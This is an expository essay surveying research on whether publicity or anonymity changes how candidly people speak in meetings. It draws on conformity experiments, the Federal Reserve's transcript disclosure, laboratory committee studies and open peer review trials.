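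Brazil's Supreme Court has broadcast its deliberations live on television since 2002, whereas US Supreme Court justices discuss their cases with nobody else in the room. Felipe de Mendonça Lopes found, in *Television and Judicial Behavior* (2018), that Brazilian justices wrote longer opinions once they were on television. Although judges usually have no voters to please, he thinks the justices were trying to maximise their exposure, much as politicians do.

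A longer opinion could also be a sign of more careful preparation. Length by itself is weak evidence about candor, since a justice can write at length without revealing her doubts. It also doesn't show whether justices became less willing to change their minds after hearing their colleagues, which is more relevant to candor. A justice who reads out a long prepared opinion on television would find it awkward to reverse herself an hour later, but this would be true to some extent in any courtroom open to the public.

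### Does an audience improve the reasons people give?

Defenders of publicity argue that it makes people give better reasons. A company that wants a subsidy can't easily justify it to the public by saying it wants the money, so it has to say the subsidy will create jobs or make food safer. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" because he thought a false appeal to the common good could still improve the outcome.

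Elster's argument depends on two constraints on speakers. A company that justifies one demand by food safety looks dishonest if it ignores food safety when that later becomes inconvenient, so it has to be consistent. It also arouses suspicion if its principle supports everything it wants, so it may have to accept some measures that cost it money. The company may end up with a smaller subsidy and stricter inspections, even though it never cared about safety.

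Elster's argument is compatible with the claim that publicity reduces candor. He assumes that speakers hide their real motives in public, and argues that the results can be better anyway. A convener could accept his reasoning and still expect franker statements in a closed meeting.

Elster also saw a drawback to publicity. He compared the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of crowded galleries. Secrecy made it easier for the American delegates to change their minds, but it also let them bargain more openly over interests such as slavery. James Madison, who was there, later said that if the delegates had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to defend their first positions. The comparison can illustrate Elster's argument but can't test it, because it covers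 only two assemblies, in very different countries.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers wrote that people meeting in private may appeal to narrow interests that they could not defend openly, while people speaking in public may flatter the audience and protect their image instead of reasoning with each other. The risk in private is probably greatest when everyone in the room has similar interests, because a speaker facing opponents already has to offer reasons that people unlike her could accept.

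The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the optimistic view of publicity on lobbyists, who should be an easy case for it. For *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), he compared how business lobbyists in the EU and Sweden argued in private letters to officials and in public statements. He found little sign that they argued more selfishly in private. An official who grants a lobbyist's request has to justify it to others, so the lobbyist needs to give public-interest reasons even in a confidential letter. In public, the companies that pay the lobbyist are also listening and want to hear him defend their interests.

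Other findings support Elster. Speakers in the parliamentary debates justified their demands more fully in public, and Vietnamese delegates with a large online audience spoke more often about draft laws. These results suggest that an audience can make people prepare and explain themselves. They are less informative about whether speakers believed the reasons they gave, or whether those reasons were public-spirited.

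### When speakers are likely to posture

A speaker is most likely to posture when she depends on an outside group for her job. In the Swiss upper house, members who stood for re-election in 2015 broke with their party 2.7 percentage points less often after votes became public, while those who were retiring did not change significantly. Few members were retiring, but they served in the same chamber under the same rules, so the contrast is fairly good evidence that the members seeking re-election were thinking about their careers. Among those seeking re-election, members with safe seats moved further toward their party than did those who had won narrowly and needed voters from outside it.

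The group must also want to hear something different from what the speaker would otherwise say. A delegate whose voters favor compromise has no reason to hide that she favors it too. On divisive issues, the group is more likely to see a concession as betrayal. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* compares public discussions of abortion in Ireland by a Citizens' Assembly of randomly chosen people and a parliamentary committee. The citizens showed a more complex understanding of the subject, while politicians and experts adapted how they spoke to the committee's more adversarial setting. The citizens had no voters or party to satisfy, which may be one reason the public setting harmed their discussion less. But they also had a different task and more help from the organisers.

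Finally, publicity changes behavior only if somebody is paying attention. In Vietnam, each additional internet subscription per 100 residents brought a delegate's page about 1,900 more views, and the delegates with the largest potential audiences seem to have changed their behavior most. But the audience can be small. Benesch and colleagues argue that Swiss parties gained more than voters from the published votes because party officials knew how to use the records immediately, while the media were slow to pass them on to the public.

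## Pressure from the people in the room

Everyone in a meeting hears who said what, even if outsiders never find out. The young Federal Reserve president whom Lawrence Roos described feared governors sitting at the same table. If most self-censorship comes from the presence of colleagues, bosses and funders, a non-attribution rule can remove only a small part of it.

Psychologists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1950s, mostly in laboratories, where they can control who is present and ask questions whose right answers they already know.

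### One person against a unanimous group

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed a group of students a line and asked them to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real subject's turn. The line they chose differed from the correct one by at least three-quarters of an inch, and people who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. Yet the 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the rounds in which the group was wrong.

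This doesn't mean that 37% of people always conform. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, most subjects gave way in some rounds and held out in others. Subjects followed the group in about 35% of the rounds in which it was wrong, but according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of them did so at least once.

Asch's figure is on the high side. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used his line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, subjects followed the majority 29% of the time, though individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The average was 25% in the experiments that copied Asch's procedure most closely. Conformity in the United States has declined since the 1950s.

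A small group can produce the effect. Asch found very little conformity when subjects faced one or two confederates and much more when they faced three. Adding more made little difference. He also told some subjects in advance that he would identify the correct lines at the end, and they conformed about as much as the others, so apparently people will go along with an obvious mistake even when they expect it to be revealed soon.

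### Fitting in and learning from others

Asch's subjects may have given answers they didn't believe, or they may have concluded that six other people were more likely to be right than they were. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated these two explanations. It called the first normative influence, the wish to meet other people's expectations, and the second informational influence, the use of other people's answers as evidence.

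Only normative influence reduces candor. If a participant changes her mind because five competent colleagues disagree with her, she is still saying what she believes when she agrees with them.

Deutsch and Gerard ran versions of Asch's experiment on 101 students at New York University. Some sat with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, and each thought the lights on his panel showed the answers of three other students. Nobody should have been able to tell whose answer was whose in this second group. Each subject judged 36 lines, and the supposed majority was wrong on 24 of them.

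Some subjects also wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had said. In another version, the experimenters promised theater tickets to every member of the five most accurate groups, so one person's mistake could keep the others from winning them. The table gives the average number of times subjects repeated the majority's mistake.

| Version | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
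| Nothing written beforehand | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on a pad, then erased it | not run | 3.90 |
| Wrote answers on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote answers on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing written beforehand, shared prize for accuracy | not run | 12.47 |

Anonymity by itself reduced these errors by only a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard report that the difference was highly significant, but this is hard to believe because each average comes from just 13 people. Even if all 26 had been equally likely to conform and anonymity had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in roughly one experiment in ten. But many subjects did not realise they were anonymous, so the experiment may have understated the effect of real anonymity.

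Bond and Smith didn't find a clear benefit either. In 14 of their 133 experiments the majority never learned the subject's answer, and conformity was about the same as in the rest. But these 14 differed from the others in many ways. The experimenter also still saw the answers, and subjects may have cared more about looking competent to a researcher than to three strangers.

The shared prize increased conformity much more than anonymity reduced it. Subjects followed the majority about half the time, even though doing so would lose the group its tickets if the majority was wrong. Seven of the 15 said afterward that they had felt an obligation to the others. This result counts against the idea that a common purpose makes people speak up. But some of the increase may have come from subjects trusting the others' judgments more, since they could reasonably expect people competing for a prize to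 look more carefully.

Writing an answer first helped a great deal, whether or not the subject signed it, perhaps partly by making people stubborn. Stubbornness improves results in the line task because a subject's first impression is almost always right. But an expert who has written down a mistaken forecast may defend it after she has stopped believing it, which is also a loss of candor.

### Paid accuracy and political opinions

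Asch's subjects lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) therefore repeated the experiment with 210 people, mostly students, at the University of Bern and paid a randomly chosen group one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Each subject sat with five confederates, who gave the wrong answer in six of the ten rounds. Unpaid subjects conformed 33% of the time and paid subjects 25% of the time, so the money removed about a quarter of the errors, though a larger payment might have removed more.

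Franzen and Mader review earlier experiments on payment, which gave conflicting results. In the most relevant one, the psychologist Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen. The chance of a $20 prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. This makes sense if people who want to be right rely more on others when they are unsure what they saw. Experts mostly meet to discuss difficult questions, so caring about the answer may not make them more independent.

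Franzen and Mader also asked the groups five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates all answered yes to a given question in some groups and no in others.

| Who should have more power or freedom? | Subjects saying yes when the group said yes | Subjects saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
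| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points. Suppose that a share $c$ of the subjects will say whatever the group says, and that the rest answer honestly, with a share $p$ of them saying yes. Then $c + (1-c)p$ of the subjects say yes when the group says yes, and $(1-c)p$ say yes when the group says no. The difference is $c$, so on this simple account about 38% of the subjects would have given whichever answer the group gave. This figure can be compared with the 33% who went along with the group on the lines, because almost nobody gets the lines wrong alone.

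But the experiment can't show that 38% of the subjects hid their opinions. The questions were general and many of the subjects had probably never thought about them, so some may have had no opinion to hide. Franzen and Mader did not ask the same questions again in private, which would have helped to distinguish subjects with no opinion from those who hid their disagreement.

In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi had some participants discuss a real local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, while others only read information that contradicted their view. According to Franzen and Mader, 38% of the first group changed their opinion, compared with 8% of the second. But a discussion exposes people to arguments as well as pressure, and the study, with 58 participants, was too small to separate their effects.

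### Public and private views on campus

For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (*American Economic Review*, 2024), the economist Luca Braghieri asked college students about sensitive social and political issues. The views they reported in public differed from those they reported in private because they were concerned about how they would look. Their public statements were also less informative, by 30% to 50% according to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university.

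A statement can be distorted without being less informative. If every student made her view sound slightly milder in public, a listener who knew this could work out what each student thought. Information is lost when students with different views say the same thing.

A little misreporting can cause a large loss of information. Suppose 50 of 100 students hold a popular view and 50 an unpopular one. All of them answer honestly in private, but in public 10 of the 50 with the unpopular view claim to hold the popular one. The share of the variation in private views that a listener can predict from public statements then falls from 100% to 67%. Braghieri's measure may be different, but in this example a third is lost even though nine in ten students tell the truth in public.

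The study is closer to a real meeting than the line experiments because the students discussed subjects people actually argue about. But it covers only subjects on which students thought one answer was more acceptable than another. A disagreement about how to interpret a test result may not be sensitive in this way, unless one interpretation has come to signal which side someone is on.

### Hiding names inside the group

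If people hold back because their colleagues can identify them, a convener could let them comment anonymously. In the 1980s researchers began to build group decision support systems, networks of computers for running meetings. Participants usually sat in one room, each at a terminal, and typed comments that the others could read without knowing who had written them.

People do criticise more freely when they are anonymous. *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990) compared groups that worked anonymously with groups whose comments carried names. The anonymous members wrote more comments, probed and criticised more, and were more likely to build on others' ideas.

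It's less clear that the groups got better results. *Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) combined 12 studies that varied anonymity while keeping the computer system the same. Anonymity's only reliable effect was to increase contributions, especially critical ones. It did not reliably improve performance.

Groups using these systems often make better decisions than groups that simply talk, but anonymity may not be the reason. The systems also structure the discussion, let everyone contribute at the same time, and replace speech with typing. Postmes and Lea argue that researchers credited anonymity with benefits that could have come from any of these features, and that anonymity's effect depends heavily on the group's norms. If members think that agreeing is part of being a good colleague, hiding their names won't necessarily change what they type.

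One experiment suggests that a group can criticize more without producing better ideas on average. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, a confederate in each group typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critic produced the largest number of original solutions and the most comments, but their solutions were no better or rarer on average. They probably had more good ideas in total because they had more ideas, but someone would still have had to pick out the good ones. The most satisfied groups worked under their own names with a supportive confederate, so the people in a meeting may not enjoy the conditions that make it most productive.

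Anonymity also has drawbacks. *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000), a laboratory study of groups trying to reach a consensus, argues that anonymity took away some means of persuasion and made discussions harder to coordinate. Members of the anonymous groups invented ways to label each other, apparently because they needed to know which comments came from the same person. These groups reached consensus about as often as the others. Experts may lose more from anonymity, because they often use a speaker's identity to judge a claim. A warning about a piece of equipment, for example, is stronger evidence if it comes from the engineer who runs it.

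Most of these experiments used groups with no history or hierarchy. For *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989) recruited managers from a large, conservative corporation. The managers discussed problems by computer under either their real names or pen names. The researchers took the results as possible evidence that managers were less inhibited under pen names, and thought some form of anonymity would be a helpful option. Because the managers took part with their peers, the experiment doesn't show whether a pen name would have made them franker with a boss.

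### The Delphi method and secret polls

In the Delphi method, experts answer a set of questions separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Postmes and Lea quote two of the method's advocates, Hiltz and Turoff, who called anonymity "one of the strongest techniques to prevent conformity to group pressures".

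In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the method reduces normative influence but deliberately keeps informational influence, since every expert learns what the others think. If the experts' answers converge, they may have learned from each other, or they may have moved toward the middle because they assumed the group knew better. A coordinator who keeps the first-round answers can at least see how much the experts disagreed before they knew the group's view.

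A secret poll does less than this but is much easier to run. It can reveal disagreement that nobody wants to be first to mention. Suppose four of nine participants doubt a proposal, and each stays quiet because she thinks she is alone. All four would learn from a poll that others share their doubts, and Asch's results suggest that a person finds it much harder to disagree with everyone than with one or two people. But if the poll shows only one doubter, she learns that she is alone, and the others may be able to guess who she is.

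The timing of the poll probably matters too. Participants who vote after a discussion have already heard which answer their colleagues favor, so even a secret ballot will reflect informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects conformed least when they had recorded an answer before hearing anyone else's. But a poll produces only a count, and someone who wants to explain her doubts still has to do it in front of everybody.

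### Answering to a boss or a funder

Colleagues in these experiments could do little more than show mild disapproval, but a boss or funder can ask someone to justify what she said and penalize her for a bad answer. Psychologists study this as accountability, which is people's expectation that they may have to explain their judgments to someone else.

Accountability can make people think more carefully. In their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that whether it does depends on the audience. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. They then have to prepare for objections from any direction. If they know what the audience believes, the easiest way to gain its approval is to agree with it. People who have already committed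 to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it.

The distinction helps explain why the same audience can produce both better preparation and less candor. An FOMC member preparing her view of the economy couldn't be sure what her colleagues would ask, so she had reason to study. By the time she spoke about interest rates, Greenspan had already told everyone what he wanted to do, so she could simply agree with him.

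Employees usually know what their boss thinks, and grantees can often guess what a funder hopes to hear, so most accountability in real meetings is probably of the less helpful kind. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. These effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory, according to the paper. Although the meeting was simulated, the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, so this is some of the more relevant evidence for expert meetings.

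### From students to experts

Bond and Smith combined 133 experiments, of which 105 used students and only 15 clearly used anyone else. The non-students did not conform significantly more or less than the students, but 15 experiments are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Few of the non-students could have been experts judging something in their own field.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size in expert meetings. Figures such as 33% come from experiments in which one person faced a unanimous group that gave no reasons, on a question with an obvious answer. Few expert meetings are like this. Participants usually disagree about several things at once, and someone with an unpopular view can argue for it. But the questions are also more ambiguous, and Bond and Smith found more conformity in the US experiments when the lines were harder to tell apart. Some of the agreement at an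 expert meeting will therefore be reasonable deference, which an observer can't easily distinguish from self-censorship.

The line experiments offer surprisingly little evidence that people conform much more when they work together and have to live with the consequences of disagreeing. Bond and Smith found little difference between majorities of friends and majorities of strangers. They also mention an experiment in which some subjects expected to do another task with the same group, and two in which the confederates outranked some of the subjects. All three variations made a negligible difference.

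These results are less reassuring than they look, because no physician or officer cares which line a subordinate picks, whereas a research director may care very much whether an employee criticises her project in front of a funder. The employee also has a lasting reason to conform, since his job may depend on the director, and no experimenter could ethically put someone's job at risk to measure the effect.

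The best evidence on people with careers at stake still comes from the FOMC, where Howes et al. found that dissenters lost influence with their colleagues. It is hard to say how often members voted with the chair to avoid this, because their votes look the same in the record as those of members who agreed.

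## Whether lost candor makes decisions worse

A committee can decide well even when its members hide some of what they think. Suppose one member of a hiring panel doesn't mention a bad reference that only she has read, and another doesn't mention his dislike of candidates from a rival university. Neither is being candid, but only her silence makes a bad hire more likely. The effect of publicity on decisions therefore depends on what members hide as well as how much.

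### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

In a 2005 article, the economist Andrea Prat studied decisions made by one person. As Swank and colleagues summarize it, outsiders always gain from seeing the consequences of the decision-maker's action but can lose from seeing the action itself. A decision-maker whose actions are watched may ignore what she knows and do what people expect an able person to do.

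An invented example shows how this can happen. An adviser has to say whether a company should keep a policy or change it, and keeping it is right 60% of the time. Smart advisers always know the answer, while the others guess. She doesn't know which kind she is and gives herself a 50% chance of being smart, so her view is right 75% of the time. If she thinks the policy should change, there is a two-in-three chance that she is right, so she should recommend changing it. But smart advisers recommend keeping the policy 60% of the time, and those who guess do so only 50% of the time. Outsiders who see only her advice will therefore think there is a 55% chance that she is smart if she says "keep" and a 44% chance if she says "change".

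Her incentive reverses if outsiders later learn which answer was right. Her reputation is then 0.67 if she was right and zero if she was wrong. When she privately favors a change, her expected reputation is 0.44 if she says so and 0.22 if she doesn't. She would also have no reason to distort her advice if outsiders never learned anything about it.

### How a closed committee can go wrong

A closed committee still has a reputation to protect, because outsiders see its decision. In the model by Swank and colleagues, a three-member committee may approve a change that only two members favor, even when the change makes sense only if all three favor it, because approval suggests to outsiders that the members agreed.

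Let $R_1$ be a member's reputation after a change and $R_0$ her reputation after the committee leaves things alone. Let $L$ be the expected loss from a change that only two members favor, and $\lambda$ the value a member places on raising her reputation from zero to one. The committee rejects such a change as long as

$$\lambda\,(R_1 - R_0) \le L .$$

In words, the value of looking unanimous must not exceed the expected harm from a change that lacks enough support. With the reputations of 0.64 and 0.46 from the earlier example, the committee starts approving bad changes once $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.5 times $L$.

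The distortion is self-limiting. If outsiders expected the committee to approve every change that two members favored, approval would no longer suggest unanimity or improve anyone's reputation. The committee therefore approves such changes only some of the time. If it approved them half the time, the gap between the two reputations would shrink from 0.18 to 0.07.

Which way the committee errs depends on which decision should require unanimity. If one favorable view should be enough for a change, keeping the current policy suggests that everyone opposed the change, and the committee changes policy too rarely. If two favorable views should be enough, either decision suggests the same amount of agreement, and secrecy does no harm.

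The economist Gilat Levy also found that secrecy can distort votes, but for a different reason. In the 2004 version of her model, as Swank and colleagues describe it, members know how able they are, and each judges a different aspect of the decision. The less able members hide their weakness by voting for the option that requires less consensus. If a change needs broad support, Levy's members are too reluctant to approve it, whereas members in the other model may be too eager. Which model fits better depends partly on whether members know how able they are, which is hard for a convener to find out.

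### Committees in the laboratory

Researchers can test these ideas more directly in a laboratory, where they know the right decision and how much each member knows. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested how publicity affected two-person committees. The details and figures below come from the working-paper version (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016).

In the experiment, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and one observer. In each round a coin toss picked a blue jar, which held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, or a red jar with the numbers reversed. Each voter saw one ball. She had a 25% chance of being well informed, in which case the ball always matched the jar's color. Otherwise the ball was drawn at random from the jar and matched its color 55% of the time. The voters took a straw poll, chatted by computer for 90 seconds,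 and then voted on the jar's color. The group chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the status quo.

Voters were paid for appearing well informed and earned nothing directly for a correct decision. The observer learned the jar's true color and then estimated the probability that a voter was well informed. The voter earned two points for each percentage point of that estimate, and the observer earned more for estimating accurately.

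Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision and gave both voters the same estimate, so they had good reason to help each other. Under full transparency, the observer also saw the straw poll, the chat and the votes. A well-informed voter never needs to change her mind, so anyone who voted against her own straw-poll answer would reveal that she was poorly informed. The theory therefore predicts that voters will stick to their first answer even after they come to think it is wrong.

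A voter who relies on her own ball is right 66% of the time ($0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.55$). If the jar is red, the group is right only if both vote red, which happens 44% of the time, so its predicted error rate is 56%. If the jar is blue, the group is wrong only if both voters are wrong, so its predicted error rate is 11%.

In a third treatment, the observer saw the votes but not the straw poll or the chat. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions, with the theory's predictions in parentheses.

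| What the observer saw | Blue jar | Red jar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3 (25.3) | 25.8 (25.3) | 27.0 (25.3) |
| Decision and votes | 15.5 (25.3) | 46.1 (25.3) | 30.8 (25.3) |
| Everything | 15.8 (11.4) | 50.7 (56.1) | 33.3 (33.8) |

When the observer saw everything, groups made almost twice as many errors with a red jar as under secrecy, but far fewer with a blue one. Both differences were statistically significant. The overall difference of six points is less certain, because each total has a standard error of more than three points, so the paper's title is a bit strong. On these figures, someone would prefer transparency if they thought wrongly abandoning the status quo was more than twice as bad as wrongly keeping it. As Fehrler and Hughes point out, this reverses Levy's 2007 result, in which secrecy favored the status quo.

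Voters were franker under full transparency than the theory predicts. In some groups the jar was red, but only the well-informed voter saw a red ball, while the poorly informed voter saw a blue one. Under secrecy these groups never made a mistake. The theory predicts that under full transparency they always will, because the poorly informed voter will refuse to vote against the ball she saw, but they made a mistake only 45% of the time. In the other cases she must have voted against her ball, although this could cost her money. In the straw poll under full transparency, about 8% of poorly informed voters lied about their ball and about another 10% stayed silent.

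Other experiments have also found that people are more truthful than self-interest would suggest. Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that open discussion led committee members to share all their information even when they had a clear reason to keep it private. Fehrler and Hughes did not find such full sharing when someone was watching the discussion.

The treatment with public votes and private talk gave the most surprising result. In theory, voters should share everything in the private chat and do as well as under secrecy. Instead, their error rates were about the same as when the observer saw everything. A likely reason is that a well-informed voter who tells her partner the answer helps him look as able as she does. Well-informed voters in this treatment were one of the two groups that clearly departed from honest reporting in the straw poll. Private discussion may therefore do little for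 candor if outsiders later judge each participant separately.

This treatment is also the closest to the FOMC before 1993, when its votes were public and its members thought their discussions were private. Making the discussion public too raised the error rate only from 30.8% to 33.3%. If the FOMC behaved like these students, its public votes alone had already caused most of the increase in errors that comes from publicity.

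In both the experiment and its theory, voters know how well informed they are and can talk to each other. Fehrler and Hughes contrast this with models, including Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2015), in which members know their ability but cannot talk. In those models, publicity causes some information to be lost but can reduce the influence of biased members. The experiment could not detect this benefit because no voter had a reason to prefer either color for its own sake.

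### Correct recommendations at the Federal Reserve

FOMC members do have such preferences. Some (hawks) worry more about inflation and tend to favor higher interest rates, while others (doves) worry more about unemployment and tend to favor lower ones. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, the economists Matias Iaryczower, Gabriel Lopez-Moctezuma and Paola Moscariello estimate how publicity affected the quality of recommendations from members with these leanings.

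Their data cover 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, with 5,570 recommendations by 102 members. In discussion, 22% of recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7% of formal votes. Before members learned about the transcripts, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Their disagreement rate then fell by about 10 percentage points, controlling for economic conditions, while the regional presidents' rate fell by two to four points, depending on the estimate. This agrees with what Meade and Stasavage found for a much shorter period.

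Less disagreement could accompany better or worse recommendations. To find out which, the researchers use a model in which the economy is in either a boom, when tighter policy is right, or a recession, when easier policy is right. Some members are experts who always know the state of the economy and recommend the right policy. The rest are imperfectly informed and want outsiders to take them for experts. Such a member recommends tighter policy if

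$$\Pr(\text{boom} \mid s_i) \ge b_i + \Delta_i G_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is her private information, and $b_i$ is the probability of a boom above which she would favor tighter policy if she had no reputation to protect. It is 0.5 for an unbiased member and lower for a hawk. $\Delta_i$ is how much she cares about her reputation, and $G_i$ is how much better she expects to look if she recommends easier policy rather than tighter policy.

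Suppose, with invented numbers, that booms and recessions are equally likely and half of all members are experts. A hawk who ignored her reputation would call for tighter policy in 90% of booms and 40% of recessions, or 65% of the time overall. An expert would do so 50% of the time. Outsiders who saw only her recommendation would put the chance that she is an expert at 43% if she called for tighter policy and 59% if she called for easier policy. This gives her a reason to wait for stronger evidence before arguing for tighter policy, and gives a dove a reason to do the same before arguing for easier policy.

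If outsiders see only the committee's decision, a member's recommendation affects her reputation only when it changes the outcome, so she has little reason to hide her leanings.

In this model, publicity moves both hawks and doves toward what an unbiased expert would say, so they disagree less and their recommendations are more often correct. Publicity improves the recommendations by making members less candid about their biases. A hawk, for example, may argue for lower rates than she wants.

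The researchers estimate that transparency led to more correct recommendations in recessions and secrecy to more in booms. This is probably because most participants were regional presidents, who tended to be hawks. Hawks rarely favor policy that is too loose in a boom but often favor policy that is too tight in a recession, so moderating their views reduces errors in recessions and increases them in booms. When the researchers weight recessions and booms by their estimated probabilities, they find that transparency would have been better throughout the period for someone who minds both errors equally. Someone who feared inflation much more than recession might still prefer secrecy. The researchers describe the effect of career concerns on accuracy as moderately positive, and plot it without stating its size.

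Publicity also did some harm, by their estimates. Members sometimes argued against what outsiders expected in order to appear knowledgeable, and transparency strengthened this tendency, especially among presidents. Presidents also became more responsive to conditions in their own regions. After 1993, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment relative to the national rate reduced a president's probability of disagreeing with the chair by about five points; before then, there was almost no relationship. In the researchers' simulations, larger differences between regions led to more errors under transparency but not under secrecy. Presidents may have been speaking partly to an audience at home, as elected representatives do.

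### How far to trust the estimates

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which recommendations were correct. The researchers infer the state of the economy at each meeting from staff forecasts, other economic data and the members' own recommendations. They assume that members reach their recommendations separately, so they treat agreement among members as evidence about the economy.

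Copying would break this assumption. Suppose everyone repeats the first speaker, who is right 70% of the time. The recommendations would always agree, and the method could put their accuracy close to 100%. Greenspan usually presented his proposal before the others responded, so if publicity made members more likely to go along with him, the estimates could show an improvement in accuracy that never happened. The researchers allow for members who agree to protect their reputations, but not for members who have already heard what the chair wants.

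The researchers also assume, unrealistically, that experts, who they estimate are about half of members, are never wrong or biased. Imitating such people will usually improve a recommendation. But if outsiders mistakenly believed that able economists always favor higher rates, a member who wanted to look able would have a reason to favor higher rates even when they were the wrong choice.

Reducing each recommendation to "hawkish" or "dovish" is probably a smaller problem, because in 86% of cases members were considering at most two staff proposals. Still, a member who wanted a small rate increase can count the same as one who wanted a large increase, so a committee could lose useful information about how far to move rates without any change in the estimated accuracy.

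It is less clear that the leanings members hid were biases. Howes and colleagues found that FOMC members disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about how interest rates affect inflation and employment. Accounting for those beliefs made the distinction between hawks and doves much less sharp. A member who favors tighter policy because she thinks it will reduce inflation with little loss of employment may be right. If she moderates her position to look like an expert, the committee misses an argument it should have heard.

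The model also assumes the committee decides by majority. In the decades that Howes and colleagues studied, the chair's preferred rate change passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. These accounts are compatible if chairs usually proposed something close to what most members wanted, and *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* reports that they generally did. But the study measures the accuracy of individual recommendations, and better recommendations from 18 advisers may not improve a decision that the chair has already largely made.

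In the main version of the model, outsiders under secrecy see only the decision, although the FOMC's votes were in fact public. The researchers test whether this difference matters by adding public votes and a cost of dissenting. They say this version fits the votes remarkably well because it correctly predicts 76% of them, but always guessing that a member votes with the chair would be correct about 93% of the time.

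The finding that governors responded more than presidents could be consistent with the study by Hansen, McMahon and Prat, even though its results for the policy discussion were stronger among presidents. That study compared newcomers with veterans, and newer presidents could have become much more cautious even if presidents as a group changed less than governors. The estimates in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* also suggest that newcomers care more about their reputations, as Hansen and colleagues assumed.

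The model also leaves out pre-meetings, so if the chair persuaded a governor the day before, it counts her shift toward his position as an effect of concern for her reputation.

### Why the laboratory and the Federal Reserve give different answers

The experiment and the FOMC study each leave out the main effect that the other finds. Voters in the laboratory had information to share but no biases, so publicity could not improve their decisions by moderating bias. Members in the FOMC model have biases but never exchange information before they make recommendations, so the model leaves out the effect Greenspan had warned Congress about, that publicity would interrupt such exchanges. An experiment that gave voters both biases and separate pieces of information would help show which effect is larger.

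The incentives differed too. Laboratory voters' earnings depended only on the opinion of the observer, who knew the right answer and judged them within minutes. FOMC members presumably cared about the economy as well as their reputations, and most outsiders would not read their words for five years. The experiment may therefore overstate people's willingness to sacrifice a good decision to look competent. It could also understate that willingness, because the students played with strangers for about two hours, while a central banker's reputation can affect the rest of her career.

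FOMC members also had less information to withhold from each other than the laboratory voters did. Howes and colleagues note that every member received the same detailed staff forecasts before each meeting. If one member kept her impression of the economy to herself, her colleagues still had most of the same evidence. In the laboratory, a well-informed voter was sometimes the only person in the group who knew the color of the jar, so her partner could learn it only from her.

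## Names, delay and detail: which part of disclosure matters

A non-attribution rule withholds speakers' names from outsiders but doesn't limit other disclosure. The FOMC's 1993 change can't isolate the effect of names, because it gave outsiders the names and a nearly verbatim record at the same time. Researchers need cases where names were added or removed and little else changed.

### Signed peer review

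Scientific journals have run the closest randomised experiments. A journal sends a manuscript to outside experts, who write comments for the authors and advise the editor whether to publish. Traditionally the reviewers know who wrote the manuscript, but the authors never learn who reviewed it. A reviewer who signs her comments has a reason to hold back, because someone she criticises may later judge her work.

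*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment on 125 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each manuscript went to two reviewers, and the researchers asked one, chosen at random, to let the manuscript's authors know their name. Two editors then rated both reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. Reviews by named reviewers scored 3.09 on average, and those by anonymous reviewers scored 3.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.12 to +0.19, which excludes the 0.4-point difference that the researchers thought would matter to an editor.

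Naming had a larger effect on who took part. Of the reviewers first invited, 35% declined if they had to be named and 23% if they could stay anonymous, so about one in six of those willing to review anonymously would not review under their own names. The difference was only just statistically significant, and two earlier trials had found no such effect. But it means the reviewers most worried about signing had probably dropped out before anyone compared the reviews.

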